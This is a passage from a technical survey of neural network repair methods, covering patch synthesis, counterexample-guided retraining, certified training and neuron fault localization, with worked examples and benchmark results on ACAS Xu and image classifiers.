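Because a patch is local, it also can't correct similar mistakes elsewhere. An image classifier has so many linear regions that a slightly altered copy of a repaired image often lies in a different one, where the patch has no effect. *A Comprehensive Study of Deep Learning Model Fixing Approaches* (You, Mo and colleagues, 2025) tested 16 repair methods under uniform conditions. As a group, REASSURE and 3M-DNN (Refaeli and Katz) corrected fewer errors than methods that retrain the whole model or adjust selected neurons. The study used a reduced form of 3M-DNN because the method requires so much computation, so the group result may understate what the full version can do.

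Chi, Ma and colleagues (2024) measured the problem directly in *Patch Synthesis for Property Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. They took digits that an attack had altered slightly to fool a classifier, repaired the classifier on those images, and then tested it on ten other attacked versions of each digit. The table gives results for the larger of their two fully connected classifiers, with changes of up to 0.1 per pixel. PatchPro is their method.

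| Digits repaired | REASSURE: other versions corrected | Time | PatchPro: other versions corrected | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 3.4% | 1,612 s | 100% | 14 s |
| 200 | 2.5% | 6,801 s | 100% | 75 s |
| 1,000 | out of time or memory | | 100% | 736 s |

REASSURE corrected every image it was given. However, the comparison favors PatchPro because PatchPro receives the whole neighborhood of each digit as its specification, while REASSURE repairs linear regions around single inputs.

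### Trained patches for whole neighborhoods

PatchPro uses one patch for each neighborhood, meaning all images that differ from a given image by at most r in any pixel, because a neighborhood can cross too many linear regions to patch one by one in practice. It also replaces the support network with an explicit test that adds the patch's output only if the input lies in the neighborhood. This confines the patch exactly, but the output can jump at the neighborhood's edge, and the repaired system is no longer a plain ReLU network.

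For the digit classifiers, each patch is a single linear layer from the 784 pixels to the ten scores, with 7,850 parameters. PatchPro trains it by gradient descent on a loss derived from the verifier DeepPoly. For every wrong label, DeepPoly uses bound propagation to compute an affine upper bound on that label's score minus the right label's score, valid over the neighborhood. Because the neighborhood is a box, PatchPro finds the bound's maximum by setting each pixel to its highest value if its coefficient is positive and its lowest if it is negative. The loss is the sum of the positive maxima. Once it reaches zero, no wrong label can outscore the right one anywhere in the neighborhood, and the patch is proved correct.

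If the loss is still positive after ten rounds of training, PatchPro halves the boxes with a large loss, because DeepPoly's bounds are tighter on smaller boxes. It cuts each box along the pixel for which the box's width times the loss's sensitivity to that pixel is greatest. All the pieces of a neighborhood still share one patch. PatchPro stops after at most 25 of these cycles and returns its current result, which has no guarantee if any loss is still positive.

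Chi and colleagues repaired between 50 and 1,000 digits at a time on three classifiers, with r from 0.05 to 0.3. PatchPro succeeded in every case, with no loss of accuracy on the test set, and took at most 21 minutes. As with PREPARED, a trivial repair always exists, because a patch can add a large enough constant to the right label's score. The loss has no term that keeps the change small.

They also repaired 35 ACAS Xu networks that violate property 2, giving each a patch as large as the network itself. The repairs took 21 seconds on average, corrected all 5,000 held-out counterexamples, and changed none of the advisories at another 5,000 test points. Katz and colleagues later judged these violations acceptable, so the result shows that the method works but not that it removed a fault. In the same test, REASSURE changed 85 percent of the advisories, far more than one would expect from its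 theorem on side effects. Perhaps γ was too small, or the test points lay close to the patches.

For large photograph classifiers, DeepPoly's bounds become too loose and require too much computation, so PatchPro attaches its patches to the second-to-last layer. It collects the features of many attacked versions of each photograph, finds the smallest box that contains them, and trains the patch on that box. Other images in the photograph's neighborhood may have features outside the box, so the repair is not proven for the whole neighborhood. In tests on up to 1,000 repaired photographs, the patches nevertheless withstood AutoAttack, a standard collection of attacks, on every photograph.

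A single patch for all the CIFAR10 photographs corrected only 8 to 18 percent of them. With ten classes, pushing every photograph toward the same label would correct a similar share, which suggests that each patch mostly learns to favor one label.

### Assigning patches to new images

Most images lie outside every repaired neighborhood. For such an image, PatchPro takes the label that the original network predicts and adds up all the patches it trained for images with that label. It uses the same patches for every image in the new image's neighborhood. If each patch favors the label it was trained for, the sum reinforces the original prediction, which would explain why accuracy on unaltered test images did not change.

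With this rule, the CIFAR10 classifiers VGG19 and ResNet18 kept accuracies of 93.4 and 88.3 percent under attack, the same as without an attack. The comparison methods stayed below 7 percent. But in this test PatchPro assigns the patches using the unaltered image, before the attack begins, and a deployed classifier usually receives only the altered image. If the original network mislabels that image, PatchPro selects patches for the wrong label and makes the mistake harder to undo. Chi and colleagues acknowledge that misclassified inputs may receive the wrong patches, and suggest running a separate detector for attacked images. The proofs for the repaired neighborhoods don't have this weakness, because there PatchPro chooses the patch by the input's position, not by the original network's prediction.

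## Retraining with a verifier in the loop

The linear programs of the previous sections find a change and its proof together. In counterexample-guided repair, training changes the weights and a separate verifier checks the result instead. The method needs no list of linear regions or vertices, and it works on any network the verifier can handle. But it may take many rounds, and nobody has proved that it always finishes for ordinary networks.

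The verifier first searches the specified region for a counterexample. If it finds one, the method adds it to a list and retrains the network until its output is allowed at every point on the list. The verifier then searches the region again. The loop stops when the verifier proves that no counterexample is left, which means the network meets the specification. Goldberger and colleagues ran a similar loop on an ACAS Xu network, but with an exact weight search instead of retraining.

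### Measuring a violation

Both steps use the function s from the beginning of the report, which is zero or positive exactly when an output is allowed. Boetius and colleagues call it the satisfaction function. *SpecRepair* (Bauer-Marquart, Boetius and colleagues, 2021) shows how to build it from a logical formula. A comparison such as y₁ ≤ y₂ becomes the difference y₂ − y₁, "and" becomes a minimum, and "or" becomes a maximum.

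Property 8 of ACAS Xu requires that, for each of the three forbidden advisories j, either clear of conflict (COC) or weak left (WL) scores no higher than j. This gives

s(y) = min over j of max(y_j − y_COC, y_j − y_WL).

Suppose clear of conflict scores 3, weak left scores 2, and the forbidden advisories score 1, 4 and 5. The three maxima are −1, 2 and 3, so s = −1. Since s is negative, the output violates the property, and the size of s measures by how much.

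Repair minimizes J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(x)) ≥ 0 for every x in A. Problems of this form, with one constraint for each of infinitely many cases, belong to robust optimization. After N rounds, the loop has N counterexamples and solves a problem with only N constraints:

minimize J(θ) subject to s(N_θ(xᵢ)) ≥ 0 for i = 1, …, N.

A network that passes verification is a minimal repair for any choice of J, as in Goldberger and colleagues' loop, but only if the retraining step finds a true minimum. Gradient descent doesn't guarantee that it will.

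### Two rounds on a straight line

An example model is y = wx + b, with w = 1 and b = −0.5. Its output must stay between 0 and 0.6 for every x between 0 and 1. The satisfaction function is s(y) = min(y, 0.6 − y), and J is the squared change in the parameters, (w − 1)² + (b + 0.5)².

The worst violation is at x = 0, where y = −0.5. Correcting this one point requires b to lie between 0 and 0.6. The smallest change raises b to 0 and leaves w unchanged, which gives y = x.

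This new model fails at x = 1, where it outputs 1. The original model output 0.5 there, which was allowed, so the first correction created the second counterexample. The next round keeps the constraint on b and also requires w + b to lie between 0 and 0.6. The closest parameters to the originals that meet both constraints are b = 0 and w = 0.6. The result, y = 0.6x, runs from 0 to 0.6 and passes verification.

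### Models for which the loop must end

The example could not have needed more than two corrections, because a linear function on a polytope takes its lowest value at a vertex, and the interval has only two vertices. The retraining step corrects every listed vertex, so none can return as a counterexample. Boetius and colleagues use this argument to prove that the loop ends for linear regression models, linear support vector machines and deep networks without activation functions, with any objective J.

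They also prove that the loop ends for a single ReLU neuron and for a linear classifier, which is a single sigmoid neuron, when A is a box. As one input increases and the others stay fixed, the neuron's output either never falls or never rises. From any worst point, one can therefore move each input in turn to one end of its range without reducing the violation, and reach a corner that is just as bad. A box with n inputs has 2ⁿ corners, so the loop ends but might need very many rounds.

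In a network with hidden layers, the worst point can lie anywhere inside the region, and it moves when the weights change. Boetius and colleagues could neither prove nor disprove that the loop always ends for such networks on a bounded region, which is the usual case in practice.

For linear models, their proof also makes the loop unnecessary. One can impose the constraints at all the vertices from the start and solve a quadratic program, which minimizes a squared error under linear constraints. Boetius and colleagues tried this on learned database indexes, where a linear model predicts the position of a key in a sorted list of 190,000 integers. With an allowed error of 100 positions, the quadratic program produced a correct model in 72 percent of cases. SpecRepair succeeded in 58 percent of cases, using at most two rounds. Ouroboros, which adds counterexamples to the training data, succeeded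 in 30 percent, using at most five. The quadratic program finds a repair whenever one exists, up to a small numerical margin, so no method could have repaired the other 28 percent of the models.

### Runs that never end

The loop can run forever if the input region is unbounded. Boetius and colleagues show this with a network that has one adjustable number θ and two outputs, ReLU(−θ) and ReLU(θ − x), whose sum must be at least 1 for every real x. Setting θ = −1 meets this requirement because the first output is then always 1. But the objective to minimize is ReLU(−θ), which is 1 at θ = −1 and 0 for every positive θ.

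Suppose the loop starts at θ = 0 and the verifier returns x = 0. The correction at that point with the lowest objective value J is θ = 1, where J = 0. The network then fails at x = 1, the next correction is θ = 2, and each further round moves θ farther from the only good solution. This example depends on both the objective and the unbounded inputs. If J were |θ|, the loop would reach θ = −1 after at most two counterexamples, because larger positive values of θ would increase J.

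The other construction depends on which counterexample the verifier returns, and it works even for a linear model on a bounded interval. The model computes θ − x, which must not be negative for any x between 0 and 1, and J is |θ|. The worst counterexample to θ = 0 is x = 1, and correcting it gives θ = 1, which is the repair. A verifier that stops at the first counterexample it finds could instead return 1/6, then 1/4, 3/10, 1/3, and so on, approaching 1/2. Each correction sets θ equal to the latest counterexample, so θ stays below 1/2.

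A small margin prevents this. If the retraining step requires s ≥ 0.01 at the listed points while the verifier still checks s ≥ 0, each new counterexample must lie more than 0.01 to the right of the last one, so the loop ends within 100 rounds.

The same reasoning applies to networks. If s can change by at most L per unit of distance in the input, a new counterexample must lie farther than 0.01/L from every earlier one, and a bounded region can hold only finitely many such points. This argument assumes that every retraining step succeeds and that the weights stay small enough for one value of L to hold throughout, so it doesn't settle the open question. The number of such points that fit in an image space is also extremely large. The argument may still help explain why the loop usually ends in practice, since Boetius and colleagues used a margin of 0.0001 in their experiments.

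### Worst, first or fastest counterexample

Boetius and colleagues tested whether the choice of counterexample matters in practice. They modified the verifier ERAN to either stop at the first counterexample or continue until it found the worst one. They also tried two falsifiers. BIM follows the gradient of s from ten random starting points, while SpecAttack uses an optimizer that searches the whole region. When a falsifier found no more counterexamples, they switched to the version of ERAN that stops at the first one. The table gives the percentage of successful repairs.

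| Task | Cases | Worst | First | BIM | SpecAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, property 2 | 34 | 82 | 100 | | 100 |
| Handwritten digits | 50 | 96 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Database index | 50 | 92 | 92 | 94 | 90 |
| Particle collisions | 100 | 90 | 90 | 89 | 88 |

Using the worst counterexample usually took fewer rounds, as expected from the theory. But finding it took so much longer that stopping at the first counterexample was faster overall in most of the ACAS Xu and digit cases. The accuracy of the repaired networks hardly differed. Every failed run either hit the time limit or reached a retraining step that could not remove the listed counterexamples, and no run took an unusually large number of rounds.

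On the digit classifier, BIM searched ten times as fast as the verifier and sometimes found worse violations. Repair with BIM was the fastest option in 70 percent of the digit cases, compared with 26 percent for the verifier alone. On ACAS Xu, however, BIM generally found no counterexamples. SpecAttack found them about ten times as fast as the verifier, but the repairs sped up by less than that. Its counterexamples sometimes led to additional rounds or to networks that took longer to verify.

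### SpecRepair and penalty functions

SpecRepair turns the hard constraints of each round into penalties, so that ordinary gradient descent can handle them. If λ is the loss function that originally trained the network, the retraining step minimizes

λ(θ) + Σ μᵢ max(0, −s(N_θ(xᵢ))).

Each counterexample adds the size of its violation, multiplied by a weight μᵢ, to the sum. It adds nothing once the network's output there is allowed. All the weights start at 1. After each training run, SpecRepair doubles the weights of the counterexamples that still violate the specification and trains again, until none do.

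The straight-line example shows why the penalty weight matters. With the squared change as the loss and the counterexample x = 0, a weight of 0.5 leaves b at −0.25, because increasing b further would raise the loss faster than it lowers the penalty. Doubling the weight to 1 moves the minimum to b = 0, which is the exact repair. A finite weight is therefore enough, at least on a problem this simple.

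SpecRepair, by Bauer-Marquart and colleagues, first searches for violating inputs with SpecAttack and calls the verifier only when SpecAttack finds none. They tested SpecRepair on 36 ACAS Xu cases with a limit of three hours each. One competitor, nRepair, leaves the original network unchanged and sends violating inputs to a modified copy. Another, the penalty method DL2, does not verify its result, so they checked its networks with ERAN. The original training data are not public, so they measured agreement as how often the repaired network gives the same advisory as the original on sampled inputs.

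| Tool | Repaired | Median agreement | Median change in scores | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecRepair | 28 | 99.5% | 0.1 | 573 s |
| nRepair | 29 | 87.6% | 1,996 | 10 s |
| DL2 | 3 | 93.4% | 6 | 10,841 s |

Goldberger and colleagues' exact search completed no repair in the time allowed.

All 28 of SpecRepair's successes concern property 2, whose violations Katz and colleagues later judged acceptable. SpecRepair ran out of time trying to repair N₂,₉'s violation of property 8, the clearest genuine fault in these networks. It also ran out of time when the network had to satisfy properties 1 to 4 as well. APRNN later repaired the same network to satisfy all five properties.

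One repaired network, N₂,₇, gave the same advisory as the original on only 14.5 percent of inputs, although its scores had changed by just 0.15 on average. Presumably the leading scores were almost tied over much of the input space, so a tiny shift changed the advisory. When Boetius and colleagues repeated this repair, using SpecAttack's counterexamples again resulted in 14.5 percent agreement, while using the verifier's resulted in 99.5 percent. Both repaired networks satisfied property 2, so proving the property would not have revealed this difference in agreement.

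Bauer-Marquart and colleagues also repaired image classifiers, requiring the correct label for every image whose pixels each differ by at most 0.03 from those of a given image. SpecRepair succeeded on all 100 handwritten digits when they were handled one at a time, and the repaired networks had a median accuracy of 96.0 percent, down from 97.8. It also succeeded on ten groups of ten digits and on three of four groups of 25. nRepair succeeded on 84 single digits but on none of the groups.

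On the CIFAR10 photographs, SpecRepair repaired 88 of 100 cases and DL2 repaired all 100. SpecRepair took about a sixth of the time and had a higher median accuracy, 69.6 percent against DL2's 61.8 percent. Both accuracies exceed the original network's 58.6 percent, probably because further training on the original data improved a network that had not finished learning. The gain is therefore not evidence that repair itself improves accuracy.

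### Retraining on exact unsafe regions

A single counterexample gives little information about the shape of the faulty region around it. In *Neural Network Repair with Reachability Analysis*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2022) compute all the violating inputs in each round and retrain the network on the corners of the region those inputs form.

Like decoupled repair, the computation splits the input region into pieces on which the network is affine. It intersects each piece's outputs with the forbidden set, then finds the inputs that produce the overlap. These inputs form unsafe polytopes. The loss is the sum, over all the polytopes' vertices, of the distance from the network's output to the nearest allowed output.

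In the report's one-input network, the output must stay between −0.8 and −0.4 for x from 0.5 to 1.5. The violating inputs lie between 0.8 and 1.5, and the bend at x = 1 divides them into two pieces. The outputs at the four ends of these pieces are −0.8, −1, −1 and −1, so the loss is 0 + 0.2 + 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.6. A loop that used only the worst counterexample would train on a single violation of 0.2, which doesn't show where the violating region begins and ends.

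Retraining moves the borders between linear regions, which decoupled repair keeps fixed, so the regions have to be recomputed in every round. However, retraining keeps the original architecture and can change every layer at once.

Exact computation also has to work in more than the two dimensions that Sotoudeh and Thakur's tool for linear regions handles. In *Safety Verification and Repair of Deep Neural Networks*, Yang, Yamaguchi and colleagues present Veritex, a tool that uses a structure called a face lattice to record how the faces of each piece fit together. Veritex also includes faster approximate methods.

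Yang and colleagues tested their repair on 35 unsafe ACAS Xu networks and report provably safe networks with negligible loss of performance. One version uses only the distance to the allowed outputs and needs no training data. The other also uses the error on ordinary data, here 10,000 points sampled from the original networks, to keep the network close to its original behavior. They also repaired the controller of a simulated rocket lander by running training episodes that start from its unsafe states. The approach's weakness is that exact analysis requires exponential computation in the worst case.

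### Training on bounds

One can also train the network to bring the output bounds from bound propagation inside the allowed set. If they end up inside, they prove the specification without a separate verifier. ART (abstraction-refinement-guided training, 2020) does this for general specifications. It divides the input region into boxes, encloses the outputs of each box in a simple shape, and uses the shape's worst violation as a training loss alongside the error on ordinary data. During training it splits boxes with a large loss, as PatchPro later did.

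The loss in ART measures the worst output that the limits allow, which may be worse than any output the network gives. In the one-input network, interval limits for x from 0.5 to 1.5 allow outputs down to −1.5, a violation of 0.7, while the true violation is 0.2. Training then changes the weights more than is needed to fix the fault. Yang and colleagues argue that such errors build up from neuron to neuron and can cause a large loss of accuracy, and they report that their comparison with ART confirmed this. ART is a rival to their own method, but the mechanism they describe is real, since PREPARED also made a needlessly large change to the one-input network.

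Certified training applies such limits from the beginning instead of repairing a finished network. Its usual purpose is local robustness. The main tool is interval bound propagation, which encloses each layer's values in a box with center μ and radius r. A layer that computes Wz + b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. For a ReLU, one applies the function to both ends of each interval. The whole calculation takes about as much work as two ordinary passes through the network, and gradient descent can reduce the resulting limits like any other loss. According to *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation* (2026), interval bounds are at the core of all recent state-of-the-art methods for certified training.

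For a classifier, the verifier bounds the correct label's score minus each of the other scores. *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* (2026) defines the goal as a sound lower limit on these differences, the smallest of which is the satisfaction function for robustness. Bounding the differences directly can give much tighter limits than bounding the scores separately. For example, if two scores are h + 1 and h, where h lies between 0 and 10, their difference is always 1, but bounding the scores separately only guarantees a difference of at least −9.

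Interval bounds lose the same kind of information deeper in the network. *Relaxation-Informed Training of Neural Network Surrogate Models* (2026) explains that interval arithmetic ignores the dependencies between a layer's inputs and that the resulting overestimate grows from layer to layer. Solving a separate optimization problem for each neuron can give tighter bounds because it accounts for these dependencies, but it takes far more computation. The paper instead adds interval bounds to the training loss as penalty terms, so that training favors weights for which the bounds are tight.

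Repair is still useful even when certified training is available. Certified training requires the training data and a willingness to retrain the network, and it minimizes an average over many inputs, so the proof can still fail on a particular region. It can also reduce accuracy a lot, as SABR and STAPS did in Tao and Thakur's comparison with PREPARED. It has also been less widely applicable. *Position* (2025), which argues that certified robustness does not yet imply security, notes that these techniques were until very recently limited to few network architectures, and that only recent work extends them to activation functions other than ReLU.

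### Certifying a range of weights

In all these loops, any further change to the weights requires a new proof. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (2025) avoids this by applying interval arithmetic to the weights as well as to the values that pass through the network. The resulting limits hold for every combination of weights within the chosen ranges. If these limits satisfy the specification, later training can move the weights anywhere within those ranges without verifying the network again.

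For the model y = wx + b with x between 0 and 1, let w range from 0.2 to 0.4 and b from 0 to 0.2. Then wx lies between 0 and 0.4 and y between 0 and 0.6, so all of these models satisfy the specification. In deeper networks, the intervals for weights and values multiply at every layer, so the output bounds widen quickly and the parameter ranges have to be narrow. A minimal repair also leaves little room for such ranges. Any increase in w or decrease in b makes the model y = 0.6x, which the loop found earlier, violate the specification, so a network that will need later updates should be repaired with a margin.

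## Locating the neurons and weights to change

The retraining loops of the previous section can adjust every weight of a network at once, but a single linear program can change the weights of only one layer. The choice of layer affects the size of the program. In the decoupled repair of N₂,₉, the 600,000 inequalities have about 150 million coefficients for the 250 weights of the last layer, and would have 1.5 billion for the 2,500 weights of a typical hidden layer. The choice of layer can also determine whether the program has a solution, as it did for N₂,₉.

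Programmers face a similar problem, called fault localization, when they look for the lines of code that cause a failure. Most localization methods for neural networks score each neuron or weight and change those with the highest scores. They assume that the neuron most responsible for a fault is also the best one to change.

### A network with two neurons

The scores are easiest to compare on a small example. Let

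f(x) = h₁ + 3h₂, with h₁ = ReLU(x) and h₂ = ReLU(x − 1),

for x between 0 and 2, and require the output to be at most 4. The output is x up to x = 1 and 4x − 3 after that, so it exceeds the limit for every x above 1.75. At the counterexample x = 2, the neurons have the values 2 and 1, and the output is 5. The inputs 0 and 1 give the allowed outputs 0 and 1.

### Gradients and forward impact

Sohn, Kang and Yoo (2019), in *Arachne*, consider only the weights into the output layer and compute two numbers for each. The gradient loss is the derivative of the loss with respect to the weight. The forward impact is the weight multiplied by the value of the neuron it comes from:

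gradient loss = ∂L/∂wᵢⱼ and forward impact = oᵢwᵢⱼ.

If the loss is the amount by which the output exceeds 4, the gradient losses at x = 2 are 2 for the weight from h₁ and 1 for the weight from h₂. The forward impacts are 2 × 1 = 2 and 1 × 3 = 3. Neither weight is higher on both measures, so Arachne keeps both. In a larger network, it first takes the 20 weights with the largest gradient loss for each faulty input, then discards any that are lower than another weight on both measures.

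Arachne then searches for new values using particle swarm optimization, which moves a group of candidate solutions toward the best ones found so far. The search favors candidates that correct the network's errors while keeping its classifications of 200 other inputs correct.

Sohn and colleagues tested this on three image classifiers whose training they had cut short. In each of 30 runs per classifier, they tried to correct one misclassified image. Arachne succeeded in 20 percent of runs on clothing, 63 percent on traffic signs and 37 percent on CIFAR10 photographs. Choosing weights by gradient alone succeeded in 27 percent of the traffic-sign runs and 20 percent of the CIFAR10 runs, and choosing them at random never worked. However, the two simpler methods changed only one weight in each run, to match the number of faulty images. Arachne usually changes several (about five on average in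 other runs with five faulty images), so part of its advantage may come from changing more weights rather than from choosing better ones.

In another experiment, Sohn and colleagues tried to stop the CIFAR10 classifier from labeling cats as dogs. These mistakes fell by 27.5 percent on the training data and 21.3 percent on the test data, but the classifier then mislabeled more dogs.

### The effect of setting a neuron's value

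Sun, Sun and colleagues (2022), in *Causality-Based Neural Network Repair*, score a hidden neuron h by the average size of the fault when they hold the neuron at a value β:

E[y | do(h = β)].

Here y measures the undesirable behavior, and "do" means that they set the neuron to β regardless of its inputs and compute the later layers from that value. They estimate the average by running the network on sampled inputs.

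In the example, we average the output y over the inputs 0, 1 and 2. Holding h₁ at 0 gives an average of 1, and holding it at 2 gives 3. Holding h₂ at 0 gives an average of 1, and holding it at 1 gives 4. Moving h₂ through its range therefore changes the average by 3, compared with 2 for h₁.

Sun, Sun and colleagues argue that gradients capture only statistical correlation. This seems unfair, since a gradient also describes the effect of an infinitely small intervention. The more useful difference is that their score covers large changes and averages over many inputs.

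The repair tool CARE takes the top 10 percent of neurons from any hidden layers and adjusts their weights with particle swarm optimization, minimizing a weighted sum of the violation rate and the classification error. On an income classifier with 139 neurons, CARE changed 13 of them. The difference between women's and men's rates of favorable predictions fell from 1.3 to 0.7 percentage points, and accuracy fell from 88 to 86 percent.

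CARE also repaired three ACAS Xu networks, including N₂,₉ for property 8 and N₁,₉ for property 7. Fewer than 1 percent of 10,000 sampled counterexamples remained for each network. When a later study reran CARE on N₂,₉, about 65 of 10,000 counterexamples still violated property 8.

The review *Causality-Driven Neural Network Repair* (2025) describes a successor, CCBR, which estimates what the network would have done if a neuron had behaved differently. The review also lists remaining problems with causal methods, such as hidden common causes and uncertainty about the causal structure.

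### Comparison with correct inputs

Another approach looks for neurons that behave differently on misclassified inputs than on correctly classified ones. *NNrepair* (2021) records the activation patterns typical of correctly classified inputs and treats a neuron as suspect if its state departs from the pattern for the right class. It then solves constraints for new weights that give each failing input the right pattern, and produces a separate repaired network, called an expert, for each class.

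In the example, h₂ is off at both correct inputs and on at the counterexample, so it is the suspicious neuron. Whenever h₂ is off, the output is at most 1, so this pattern guarantees an allowed output. But an output can also be allowed when h₂ is on, as at x = 1.5, where the output is 3. Switching h₂ off at x = 2 requires lowering its incoming weight from 1 to 0.5, although lowering it to 5/6 is enough to bring the output down to 4. Copying the pattern of correct inputs can therefore change a weight more than the specification requires.

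*Prophecy* (Gopinath, Păsăreanu and Usman, 2025) presents a tool that automatically learns which patterns of neuron states predict a network's behavior. The tool records the neurons' states on many inputs and trains a decision tree to predict the behavior from them. Each path through the tree gives a rule, such as "if these neurons are on and those are off, the network outputs 2". One rule for the digit 2 fixed the states of 15 of the 32 neurons in a layer. Of the test images that matched the rule, 94.7 percent were correctly classified twos, but the rule covered only 18.4 percent of all correctly classified twos.

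Prophecy can use the Marabou verifier to try to prove a rule for a box of inputs around the training examples that match it. If this fails, the tool narrows the query to the activation values of one example, and finally to that single input, where the proof always succeeds. Interpreting a successful result therefore requires knowing which region the proof covers.

BIRDNN, by Liang, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Repairing Deep Neural Networks Based on Behavior Imitation*, compares the neurons' values instead of their on/off states. For a faulty input xₙ, a neuron's responsibility is the sum of its differences from all the sampled correct inputs xₚ:

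r = Σₚ |h(xₙ) − h(xₚ)|.

With 0 and 1 as the correct inputs, h₁ scores |2 − 0| + |2 − 1| = 3 and h₂ scores |1 − 0| + |1 − 0| = 2. BIRDNN would therefore select h₁, while CARE would select h₂. The formula does not account for how strongly a neuron affects the output. Multiplying a ReLU neuron's incoming weights and bias by ten and dividing its outgoing weights by ten leaves the network's function unchanged but makes the neuron's score ten times as large.

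The score's advantage is speed. Liang and colleagues repaired the same three ACAS Xu networks by changing ten neurons in each. BIRDNN located the neurons in less than 0.1 seconds, compared with 36 to 41 seconds for CARE, and completed each repair in about 17 seconds. For each network, the repair removed every violation among 10,000 test counterexamples and kept the sampled correct inputs correct.

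### Bounds over a whole region

All these scores depend on which inputs are sampled. VeRe, a method by Ma, Yang and colleagues (2024), instead uses a verifier's bounds over an input region. These bounds come from linear relaxation, which encloses each ReLU between straight lines.

In the example, the weighted sum of h₂ runs from −1 to 1 as x goes from 0 to 2. The line above the ReLU is half that sum plus one half, or x/2, so the output is at most x + 3(x/2) = 2.5x. In this bound, the weighted sum of h₁ has a coefficient of 1 and that of h₂ has 1.5, so h₂ is the more influential neuron.

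At x = 0.5, h₂ is off and its gradient is zero, although it causes much of the violation elsewhere in the region. Because a gradient at one point can miss such neurons, *Counterexample Guided Branching via Directional Relaxation Analysis in Complete Neural Network Verification* (2026) uses relaxation coefficients to choose which neurons a verifier should examine more closely. These coefficients improve on gradients only for neurons that can switch within the region. A neuron that is off throughout gets a coefficient of zero, even if switching it on would be the best repair.

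A score computed from these bounds does not prove a repair, because the bounds hold only for the original weights.

### Shapley values and provenance graphs

Sun, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Shapley-Guided Neural Repair Approach via Derivative-Free Optimization*, score neurons with Shapley values, which come from the theory of how to divide a group's earnings fairly among its members. Suppose each neuron moves from a reference value r to its actual value h. For two neurons, the Shapley value of h₁ is the average effect of moving it before and after the other:

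½[F(h₁, r₂) − F(r₁, r₂)] + ½[F(h₁, h₂) − F(r₁, h₂)].

Here F is the output as a function of the two neurons' values. With references of zero, the values at x = 2 are 2 for h₁ and 3 for h₂, which add up to the output of 5. A large network has too many possible orders for exact computation, so the tool, SHARPEN, approximates the values in one backward pass.

To repair a backdoor, SHARPEN computes these values in both the faulty network and a clean one, on the same input. It ranks the layers by their average difference, then ranks the neurons within the highest-ranked layers. If the clean version of the example had an output weight of 2 for h₂ instead of 3, both neurons would have a Shapley value of 2 there. The differences would be 0 and 1, which correctly identifies h₂ as the altered neuron. However, the clean network in these experiments is the one from before the attack, and anyone who still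 has it could use it instead of repairing the faulty one.

SHARPEN then adjusts the selected neurons using CMA-ES, an evolutionary search that needs no gradients and learns from earlier candidates which weights should change together. On a CIFAR10 classifier, SHARPEN reduced the success rate of three backdoor attacks by 98.7 percent on average and accuracy by about 1 percent. On a larger classifier, one repair reduced accuracy by 11.3 percent. Backdoor repairs took 80 seconds on average. CARE took almost four hours, mostly to locate neurons in the largest network.

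*DeepProv* (Ben Hmida, Amich and colleagues, 2025) represents each run of a network as an "inference provenance graph", in which the nodes are neurons and the edges show the flow of values between them. To make a classifier more robust, it collects graphs for ordinary images and for images altered by an attack, then trains a second neural network to tell the two kinds apart. The nodes and edges that matter most for distinguishing them become candidates for repair.

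DeepProv changes or switches off activations while the network runs, leaving the weights unchanged. Repairs to a single layer improved accuracy under attack by about 55 percent on average, and in some cases switching off one neuron improved it by 20 percent. In the two-neuron example, switching off h₂ would keep the output within the limit everywhere, but it would also lower the output at x = 1.5 from 3 to 1.5, although 3 was already allowed.

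### Whether the responsible neuron is the best one to change

The scores disagree even on this small network:

| Score | h₁ | h₂ |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient loss of the output weight | 2 | 1 |
| Forward impact | 2 | 3 |
| Causal effect over the neuron's range | 2 | 3 |
| Difference from correct inputs | 3 | 2 |
| Coefficient in the upper bound | 1 | 1.5 |

Which neuron is better to change depends on what the repair should minimize. Among the output weights, the smallest sufficient change is to lower the weight from h₁ by 0.5, because h₁ has the larger value at x = 2. The weight from h₂ would have to fall by 1. But lowering the weight from h₁ also halves every output between 0 and 1, all of which were already correct, while changing the weight from h₂ does not affect them. Lowering the incoming weight of h₂ from 1 to 5/6 is better than either repair because it is a smaller change, only 1/6,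 and affects no output below x = 1. Arachne would not find this repair because it considers only the output layer.

The best direct evidence for localization comes from an experiment by Sun, Chen and colleagues. They repaired the highest-ranked neurons, the lowest-ranked ones, or a random selection of the same size. The table shows the percentage by which each repair reduced the fault.

| Fault | Highest-ranked | Random | Lowest-ranked |
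|---|---|---|---|
| Backdoor | 99.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| Adversarial attack | 95.0 | 0.5 | 0.7 |
| Unfairness by race | 90.8 | 36.4 | 16.7 |

The choice of neurons clearly mattered in the two image classifiers, but if the random neurons came from the whole network, much of the difference could come from choosing the right layer. In the much smaller income classifier, random neurons achieved over a third of the improvement.

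The results on ACAS Xu are less favorable to localization. Liang and colleagues limited BIRDNN to one layer of N₂,₉ at a time, and it corrected at least 99.96 percent of the test counterexamples with each of the six layers they tried. Five neurons were enough in every layer, although one or three sometimes were not. Liang and colleagues did not compare these neurons with random ones, so the experiment can't show that the responsibility score helped, but it does suggest that no particular layer contains the fault. This is compatible with Sotoudeh and Thakur's proof that only the last layer has a repair, because their method keeps every neuron's state fixed and must meet every constraint exactly.

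### Adding a proof to a heuristic choice

Arachne, CARE, SHARPEN and DeepProv check their repairs on test data and prove nothing about a region. NNrepair solves exact constraints, but only for the failing inputs it is given. BIRDNN offers a statistical guarantee. If a share q of sampled inputs was correct before the repair, the repair corrects a share u of the faulty ones and breaks a share v of the correct ones, then a random input is now handled correctly with probability

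q(1 − v) + (1 − q)u.

If 10,000 independent samples show no violation, one can be 95 percent confident that fewer than about 0.03 percent of inputs violate the specification. This bound on the violation rate for random inputs does not give the probability that the specification holds, and infinitely many counterexamples can remain.

A heuristic score can nevertheless choose the weights for a provable method. In decoupled repair, let S be the selected weights in one layer. The linear program keeps only their changes Δ_S and the matching columns of the Jacobian:

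C_x J_{x,S} Δ_S ≤ d_x − C_x N(x) for every key point x.

Any solution meets the specification, even if the score used to choose the weights was poor, because every constraint still applies. A retrained network that passes a verifier also meets it, because the verifier checks the finished network regardless of how the weights were chosen. *Towards Repairing Neural Networks Correctly* (2020) uses verification results both to find the neurons most relevant to a violation and to guarantee that the repaired network meets the specification.

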